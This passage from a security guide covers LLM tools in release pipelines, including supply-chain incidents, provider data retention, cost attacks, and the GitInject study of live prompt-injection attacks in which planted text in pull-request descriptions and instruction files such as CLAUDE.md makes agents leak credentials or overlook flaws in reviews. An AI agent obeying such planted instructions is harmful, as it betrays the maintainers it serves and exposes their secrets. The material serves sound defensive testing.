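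A gateway or provider can read the text sent to the model and alter the answer. The maintainers already check the answer as if an attacker had chosen it, so an altered answer can do no more harm than a successful prompt injection. The client library is more dangerous because it runs inside the job and can access everything the job can.

LiteLLM, a popular Python package, works as both a client library and a gateway. On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the upload apparently bypassed the project's release pipeline. The maintainers believe the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran in that pipeline, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes it to a token exposed through Trivy. The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords,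 and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that had started with Trivy five days before and reached another Python package, telnyx, three days after.

LiteLLM reports that the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, since PyPI runs the registry and breaks the time down into stages. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions. LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 152 minutes, so nearly half of all installs took whatever version was newest.

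Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image avoided the malware because that image fixes the version of each dependency. The library's maintainers can get the same protection from a lock file that includes a hash of each package. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` isn't enough, because it records versions without hashes. Waiting three days before accepting new versions would also have kept the malware out, but maintainers need a way to skip the wait for urgent security fixes.

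The job that contacts the model holds only the service's key and has no token permissions. If it had installed version 1.82.8, the attacker would have got that key and perhaps the pull-request text, but no means of publishing. The maintainers could also do without a client library, since a plain model call is a single web request that takes a few lines of code. A project that uses one provider has little need for a gateway either. If the maintainers use an agent with a proxy that holds the key, they should pin the proxy's version too.

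### What leaves the project

For the public library, the text of a merged pull request is already public, so sending it to a provider reveals almost nothing. Three kinds of material need more care.

A release pipeline can send the provider three kinds of sensitive data. The first is unreleased code from a private repository. A plain model call sends only what the script selects, while an agent may send any file it opens. The second is an undisclosed security fix. Maintainers often prepare these fixes in private, and if they run the tool on one before the release, the provider receives a description of a flaw that every user still has. The third is secrets in build logs, which a tool that explains failed tests might send along with the error message.

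Each provider's terms determine how long it keeps this material. The table draws on Anthropic's *API and data retention*, OpenAI's *Your data* and Google's *Additional usage policies*, and covers ordinary paid use of each company's API.

| Provider | Training on the text | Usual retention | Exceptions to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only with express permission | Up to 30 days | Up to two years if its safety systems flag the content |
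| OpenAI | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | The Responses API also stores answers for at least 30 days unless the request sets `store` to false |
| Google | Only if the customer agrees to share data | 55 days for abuse monitoring | Requests that use Google Search have their own 30-day storage, which customers can't turn off |

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* promises deletion within 30 days. Its developer documentation instead promises not to keep prompts by default, except for its strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which require 30-day retention. Maintainers can plan for 30 days in either case.

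Price can also affect privacy. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a "Contributor Tier" that cuts the price of some models by up to half if customers let Google use their data, including to improve its machine-learning technologies. Human reviewers may read the shared data. The discount may be worth it for merged pull requests in a public code library, but not for a private security fix. Google also turns on a separate customer-visible log for projects created since 26 October 2026. It keeps data for up to 55 days by default, and owners can shorten that period or turn the log off.

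All three companies offer some customers zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep prompts and answers after responding. Customers usually need approval, and the arrangement excludes some features and has other exceptions. The terms can also change quickly. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic required 30-day retention for Fable 5, overriding earlier zero-retention agreements. Less than three months later, complaints from businesses led Anthropic to offer eligible customers zero retention for the next version, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Maintainers should reread the terms whenever they change models.

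### Redaction, private deployments and local models

Redaction means removing sensitive parts before the script sends the text. Filters for secrets miss unfamiliar keys, so it is safer to leave out build logs. Redaction doesn't work well for security fixes, because the meaning of the description is itself sensitive. The maintainers should write the release notes line for a security fix themselves and add it after the tool has finished.

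A company can also reach a model through its own cloud account. This can keep the data with a supplier the company already trusts, but someone may still store it. In July 2026, Google Cloud kept prompts to Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days and required customers to share them with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. According to Anthropic's current documentation, however, the retained data is kept within the cloud provider's environment. A company that cares who holds its data should get the current terms in writing.

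If the model runs on the project's own machine, no text has to leave that machine. The maintainers also decide when to change the version, and nobody else can withdraw it. However, they need suitable hardware and have to keep the software up to date. A model small enough for that hardware may write worse notes and resist prompt injection less well, so it needs the same limits as an outside service. The model's files are also a dependency, so the maintainers should check them against a recorded digest.

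An outside service with ordinary terms is probably good enough for the public library, as long as the maintainers keep private fixes and logs out of the prompt.

### Refusals, outages and withdrawn models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer. It got permission to restore access on 30 June and planned to start the next day, according to its announcement as quoted by Willison (2026). A pipeline that could use only Fable 5 would have had no working model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a pipeline with a tested backup model could have continued.

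Configuration can cause a similar failure. If an organisation with zero retention calls Fable 5 without enabling the storage that this model requires, Anthropic's service returns an error. Upgrading the tool by changing one model name may therefore cause every call to fail.

A model service may be most likely to refuse requests during urgent releases, such as security fixes. Forrester reported that when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's safeguards could block cybersecurity questions and pass them to an older model. This happened in under 5% of sessions, but release notes for a security fix describe a vulnerability, so they seem more likely than ordinary notes to trigger such a safeguard. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

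The script should set a time limit for each call, perhaps one minute, and retry once or twice if the service is overloaded or doesn't respond. It should not keep asking after a refusal or an answer that fails its checks, because each further answer gives a malicious description another chance to work. It should also treat an answer cut off by a length limit as a failure, even if the part it received looks usable.

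Once the retries run out, the right response depends on the tool's role.

| Response | The tool only gives advice | The release needs the tool's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the release | Delays users for the sake of a draft that a person could write | Keeps the check, but needs a maintainer who can overrule it |
| Continue without the tool | Works well if a maintainer writes the notes and chooses the version | Lets anyone who can make the call fail remove the check |
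| Use a stored fallback | Works if ordinary code lists the merged pull requests | Is unsafe if the fallback is an earlier approval of different code |

An attacker may be able to cause a failure, for example with a description that exceeds the model's input limit or that the provider's safeguards block. If the pipeline then continues automatically, the attacker bypasses the tool's check without fooling the model.

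The library's maintainers should continue without the tool, because it only gives advice. Ordinary code can list the pull requests' titles, and a maintainer can edit the list and choose 2.4.2 or 2.5.0. As when an answer fails its checks, the script should not fill in a default version number.

### Different answers to the same input

If the maintainers run the tool twice on the same twelve pull requests, it may write different notes and even propose different version numbers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and services usually choose among the likely ones partly at random. One different choice early in the answer changes the text the model continues from.

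Turning this randomness off makes answers more consistent but may not make them identical. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy service may group requests differently at different times, which can change the order. If `patch` and `minor` are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model returns.

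The provider may also have changed the model. For example, OpenAI plans to point its two model names ending in "latest" at newer models as they come out, and to adjust prices to match. Maintainers should choose a name that refers to a fixed version where the provider offers one. Even then, a safeguard may pass a request to another model.

Variation in the tool's text causes trouble if that text ends up in the package. A maintainer can check a release by rebuilding it only if the build is reproducible, meaning that it gives an identical package every time. If the build calls a model and puts the answer in a changelog file, the rebuilt package can differ from the original even though nobody has tampered with either. The maintainer then has to examine every difference to tell a harmless change of wording from an attack.

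The simplest solution is to publish the notes only on the release page. If users expect a changelog inside the package, a maintainer can commit the finished text along with the version number before the build starts. The build then reads the notes as a source file and never contacts the model.

It also helps to record the model's full name, the prompt, the pull-request text and the original answer. Rerunning the prompt may not reproduce that answer, but the record shows what the model received, even after the provider has deleted its copy. The record needs the same protection as the most sensitive text in it.

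### What a stranger can make the project spend

Providers charge by the token, with separate prices for the text they receive and the text they return. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 in November 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the library's monthly release needs 30,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, the call costs

30,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 + 2,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.08

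The tool therefore costs about a dollar a year, as long as it runs only for releases.

Suppose the maintainers also preview the notes whenever someone updates an open pull request, and include the changed code in the prompt. An outsider could submit a change that takes 900,000 tokens. Each preview would cost $1.82, and a script that updated the pull request once a minute for eight hours would trigger 480 previews and a bill of about $874. With Claude Fable 5.2, which costs four times as much, the bill would be about $3,494. Security researchers call this a denial-of-wallet attack, and it works even if no prompt injection succeeds.

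The maintainers can cap each run at 40,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, which limits its cost to $0.10. They can then allow each author five previews a day. An attacker can open more accounts, so the maintainers also need a combined daily limit for all authors. If that limit is 50 previews, strangers can spend at most $5 a day, or $150 in a 30-day month. Ordinary code has to count the tokens and runs before it calls the model, because an email alert would arrive only after the money was spent.

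Agents are harder to budget for because they call the model many times in one run. In GitHub's example of six runs of an issue-sorting agent, five cost between $0.25 and $0.39 each, while the sixth took 44 turns and cost $1.01 before it reached its cap. By default, GitHub Agentic Workflows limits a run to $10 and a workflow to $50 a day. The daily limit still allows a workflow to spend $1,500 in a 30-day month, so a small project should lower these defaults.

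When a workflow exceeds its daily budget, GitHub skips the agent. An attacker who uses up the budget on previews can also make the tool unavailable for a release. The maintainers should give release runs their own key and a separate budget that outsiders' pull requests can't use up.

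## Testing the controls together and watching them in use

The library's maintainers have set up permissions, output checks, budgets and a separate publishing job. One wrong line in a workflow file can disable any of these, and some faults appear only when the parts run together. Before relying on the pipeline, the maintainers need to know how often attacks on the model succeed and what the other controls then do.

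### Live attacks in disposable repositories

Most published tests of prompt injection run in a simulator, which fakes the results of an agent's commands. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to attack real GitHub workflows instead. They first posted their study in June 2026 and have since revised it. For each run, GitInject creates a new public repository, adds the workflow and its secrets, plants the attack and triggers the workflow. When the workflow finishes, GitInject inspects the result and deletes the repository.

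GitInject judged most attacks by what happened in the repository, for example whether a comment contained a token, so a manipulated model couldn't influence the verdict. But a successful attempt to make a reviewer overlook a flaw leaves no such trace, so a second model judged these attacks and the researchers checked each verdict by hand.

The eleven attacks were designed to steal credentials, discover private repositories, get a flawed change past a reviewer or run up the owner's bill. The researchers tested workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each attack five times per model. On GitHub, the five runs always gave the same result. Of 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 worked on at least one model.

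The researchers used the providers' own examples for all the GitHub workflows, and made one change. They gave Google's workflow the riskier `pull_request_target` trigger, which Google documents with a security warning, because pull requests from outsiders otherwise get no secrets. The theft of the Gemini key therefore shows the danger of that trigger, not of Google's default.

### Descriptions and instruction files

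The next table shows how many attacks succeeded through each route. It leaves out the attack on the owner's bill, which worked in all four workflows.

| Model | In a description or issue | In an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 (each) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
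| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash (each) | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in a description or issue, but seven followed both attacks in an instruction file. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from their companies, resisted the attacks by both routes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also its company's newest model in the test, followed both instruction-file attacks. All nine models now have successors, and two instruction-file attacks per model are too few to establish a trend.

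The researchers also sent the same request for the Gemini key by both routes. On all three Gemini models, it worked from GEMINI.md but failed from a description. They then had a model write ten rewordings of each of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 versions worked from CLAUDE.md and none worked from a description, so for that model the route mattered far more than the wording.

Whether an attack succeeds can also depend on the platform. When Isbarov and colleagues moved two of the attacks to GitLab, the results matched those on GitHub. But on Hugging Face, an attempt to steal a token through a description succeeded in all five runs, after failing every time on the other two platforms. Maintainers who move their pipeline to another service should therefore retest it.

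### What each defence stopped

The researchers then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request: four attempts to steal credentials, four to get a flaw past the reviewer, and one to run up the bill. They also gave each configuration five review tasks with no attack in them to see how useful the agent remained.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Honest tasks completed |
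|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| No stored checkout credential | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restricted tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Only trusted authors can trigger the agent | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Cheap combination (no stored credential, restricted tools, no Markdown) | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
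| Full combination (cheap combination plus trusted authors) | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

Setting `persist-credentials: false`, a one-line change, stopped three of the four thefts without making the agent less useful. The fourth targeted the Gemini key, which the checkout step doesn't store. Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four, because each needed a shell command, but one of the legitimate tasks also needed a shell. Neither defence protected the reviewer's judgement, because an instruction to overlook a flaw works without any command.

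The cheap combination of controls did not prevent the inflated bill or one misleading review, which came from a pull request description. An outsider's oversized pull request cost the owner $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7 when the model complied, and $0.32 even when it refused. Only a limit that applies before the model call prevents these charges.

In the table, the trusted-author rule stopped as many attacks as the full combination and kept one more honest task, but this doesn't show that it is the better defence. All nine attacks came from outsiders' pull requests, so a rule against running on those pull requests was bound to stop them. The rule would not help if a maintainer had already merged a hostile instruction file, though the other defences might. The library's tool also has to cover outsiders' merged changes, so to apply the rule, the maintainers would have ordinary code list those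 changes by title and give the model only the maintainers' own changes.

Advisory-only permissions let the agent comment on a change but not merge it. All nine attacks still worked because none required merging. The agent could still leak a credential, post a misleading review or run up the bill. The restriction does stop a manipulated agent from merging a bad change by itself, but the score doesn't measure that. It is worth having, as long as nobody treats the agent's review as evidence that a change is safe.

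The suite also has gaps. The table excludes the two attacks that arrive through issues, and none of the eleven attacks poisons a cache, the likely route in the Cline theft. Removing Markdown files doesn't cover other formats that agents load, such as Gemini CLI's custom commands, and the researchers didn't test attacks through those formats. They also didn't test self-hosted runners or a tool that drafts release notes. The library's maintainers can use the table to choose defences, but they need their own tests to find out whether those defences work in their pipeline.

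### Why simulators missed real attacks

Isbarov and colleagues also ran ten attack tasks in three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the results with live runs. They could match 69 combinations of attack, model and task across the simulators and the live runs. In 14 of these, the attack succeeded live. The best simulator found four of the 14, and the worst found none.

A model could obey the attacker completely and still look safe in a simulator. On a real runner, for example, the checkout step may leave a token on disk, where an agent that searches for it will find it. The simulators had no real checkout step, so the same search returned nothing and counted as a failed attack. Two of the tasks had the opposite problem. They worked in simulation, but a real sandbox blocked them by hiding a variable or closing a network connection.

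The miss rate would probably be lower for other attacks, because the researchers designed six of the ten tasks around things that exist only on a real runner. The simulators were built for other purposes. They are still useful for studying how a model responds to different wordings, but they can't show whether a particular pipeline is safe.

A live test can also mislead if the tester uses the wrong account. In one experiment, text in a failed test's log led an agent to move a release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When it was tried from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks first. The researchers dropped the attack because only someone who could already push code could carry it out. The library's maintainers should run their tests from an account without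 write access.

### What a clean test proves

An attack with a 40% chance of success per run would still fail in all five runs about 8% of the time.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, used this to work out how common a side effect could be when none of the patients in a small trial had it. They looked for the highest rate p at which n clean results in a row would still have probability α:

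(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), five runs in which the attack fails give an upper limit on its success rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. Isbarov and colleagues used the Wilson interval, a slightly different method, and got 43.4%. By either method, an attack that failed all five times could still work more than 40% of the time.

The next table applies the formula to longer tests. The costs assume $0.08 per call, the price of the library's monthly release notes.

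| Clean runs in a row | Upper limit on the success rate | Cost of the calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $0.40 |
| 20 | 14% | $1.60 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $8 |
| 299 | 1.0% | $24 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $240 |

For longer tests, the limit is close to 3/n, so about 300 clean runs lower it to 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 tries would probably still succeed at least once.

The limit also applies only to the attack tested. Three hundred runs of one description are weak evidence about a description with different wording, or about the same words in an instruction file. Similarly, in The Decoder's figures, Claude Opus 5 had a clean result in browser scenarios but not on Gray Swan's benchmark.

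Attackers who adapt make the problem worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that broke most of twelve published defences. Two of these defences changed only the prompt. One marked the trusted text, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these two, a fixed set of attacks had a success rate as low as 1%, but a search program that adapted the wording of its attacks to each defence raised the rate above 95%.

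If an attack works in run 200, the maintainers may reword the prompt and start again until they get 300 clean runs. The final prompt would withstand their own test attack, but to learn anything about other attacks, they need to test it with wordings they didn't use while improving it.

### A test plan for the library

The maintainers can test in a disposable copy of the repository with the same workflow files, a different package name and a model key with a small budget. They can use a second GitHub account without write access to act as the outsider.

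A team can start with a static scan, using a program such as TaintAWI from Wang and colleagues, and then read the library's own script themselves, because the scan may miss flaws in it.

The team should then test the worst case by temporarily replacing the model call with a few lines of code that return whatever hostile answer they choose. They can try an answer with a missing field, a pull request from another release, a link in a description or far too many entries. The checks should reject each of these, and the release workflow should never start. An answer of `patch` for a release that removes a public function should pass the format check but fail the comparison of public functions. The checks are ordinary code that gives the same result every time, so one run per case is enough.

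To test the model itself, the maintainers need to plant instructions in pull request titles and descriptions, in commit messages and, if the tool is an agent, in instruction files. The requested result can be harmless and easy to detect, such as an unusual word in the draft or `patch` for a breaking change. The maintainers should also run the same pull requests without the planted instructions, because the model may choose the wrong version number on its own. In one of GitInject's attacks, Claude found a security flaw when the repository had no CLAUDE.md, but missed it when a hostile CLAUDE.md contained instructions on where not to look.

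Most of these runs don't need GitHub. GitInject can rebuild the prompt from the workflow file and call the model directly, which takes under five seconds per run, while a live run takes one to two minutes. For 300 runs, that is about 25 minutes locally or five to ten hours live. The maintainers can run most of the test locally and confirm a few cases on GitHub, where the permissions and the sandbox are real.

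Decoy credentials test whether the tool can reach something it shouldn't. A decoy is a fake key that opens nothing and sends an alert if someone tries to use it. The maintainers can put one among the release workflow's secrets and another in their private companion project, since Levi's GitLost attack took a file from a private repository. After each test, they search the drafts, comments and logs for the decoys. An attacker can disguise a stolen key so that the search misses it, but trying to use the key still sends an alert. The decoys can stay in place after the test.

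To test how the pipeline handles a service failure, the maintainers can supply a wrong key, block the connection, cut an answer short and exhaust the budget. Each time, the pipeline should produce a plain list of pull-request titles, leave the version number blank and notify a maintainer, a step that is easy to forget. Isbarov and colleagues describe an attack they chose not to test, in which outsiders submit text that breaks the provider's content rules until the provider suspends the project's key. The automated reviewer then stops posting reviews, and the maintainers may attribute the failed runs to a temporary fault.

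The tests with hostile answers are quick enough to run automatically whenever someone changes a workflow file, the script or a dependency. A new model or prompt requires the 300-run test as well, which costs about $24 for each attack. Even if nothing in the pipeline changes, the maintainers should add newly published attacks every few months. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout their competition. Agents may also start loading new kinds of instruction file after an update, and old tests won't cover those.

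### What to log and when to stop the tool

GitHub notes that it can intervene at any point where it can observe an agent's communication. The library's plain model call has few such points, so its log can be short.

| What to record | Sign that should stop the tool |
|---|---|
| Who or what started the run, and which pull requests it read | A run that no merge or release explains |
| The model's full name, the prompt, the answer and the cost | An unfamiliar model name, or spending above the daily limit |
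| Which output check failed, and for which pull request | Repeated failures that involve the same contributor |
| Network connections, if the tool is an agent | An attempt to reach anything except the model service |
| Any appearance or use of a decoy credential | A single one |
| Each package's version, commit, digest and approver | A version on npm without a matching approval |

The last two signs should stop the release workflow as well, because they suggest that an attacker has got beyond the tool. For the others, switching off the notes workflow and writing the notes by hand is enough. False alarms therefore do little harm, and the library can stop the tool on weak evidence. A project that can't release without its tool would need stronger evidence before stopping it.

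Ordinary code should look for these signs because, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, agents' logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The agent's final answer can't replace the log, because a successful attack may leave no trace in the answer. The log has to be stored where the tool can't write, or a manipulated agent could edit it.

Hidden text addressed to an AI is, by itself, weak evidence of an attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) measured such text on GitHub and found that most of it came from projects coordinating their own agents. The maintainers can remove hidden text before the model call and log the removal, without stopping the tool each time they find it.

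### Revoking credentials and auditing releases

The attack on Trivy, the scanner linked to the LiteLLM compromise, shows why the order of steps in a response matters. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, says in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers took a privileged token from Trivy's GitHub workflows in late February 2026. The company replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. *CVE-2026-33634 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), adds that the replacement took a few days. During that time, the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

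On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of its GitHub action to malicious code. Aqua Security contained this within about three hours. Three days later the attacker published more malicious versions and made some of the company's internal repositories public.

If the library's maintainers suspect that an attacker has got beyond the tool, they can respond in this order:

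1. Disable both workflows, cancel any running jobs so that their tokens expire, and leave staged packages unapproved.
2. Copy the logs, prompts and answers to a safe place before the services delete them.
3. Revoke every credential the attacker could have reached, starting with those that can publish a package or change the repository. Remove the release workflow's publishing identity from npm, and revoke the model service's key last.
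4. Try each old credential and confirm that the service rejects it. Cline trusted a management page and left the exposed token active.
5. Delete all caches, and only then create new credentials.
6. Audit every release since the earliest date on which the attacker could have had access.

For Trivy, an audit that started with the malicious release on 19 March would have left out about three weeks in which the attacker may have had access.

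The audit should start from the registry's list of versions, because the project's own list omits any release the maintainers don't know about. In a message to a security mailing list, Jeremy (2026) reported that two malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub, a registry for container images, had no matching release or tag on GitHub. The library's maintainers can match each version on npm to an approved commit, a digest and the person who approved it. With twelve releases a year, this takes perhaps half an hour.

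They should also check that old tags still point to the commits recorded at release. Trivy's attacker copied the names, dates and messages from the original commits onto the malicious ones, so the history looked normal at a glance. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the altered releases. Comparing the tags with the recorded commit identifiers would have exposed the change. The altered action's output gave users no warning either, because the action stole their credentials first and then ran the usual scan.

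If the audit finds a version that nobody approved, the maintainers ask npm to remove it, publish a clean version and tell users which credentials may be exposed. They can keep releasing without the tool while they investigate. Before they switch the tool back on, they add a test that reproduces the attack and run the whole plan again.
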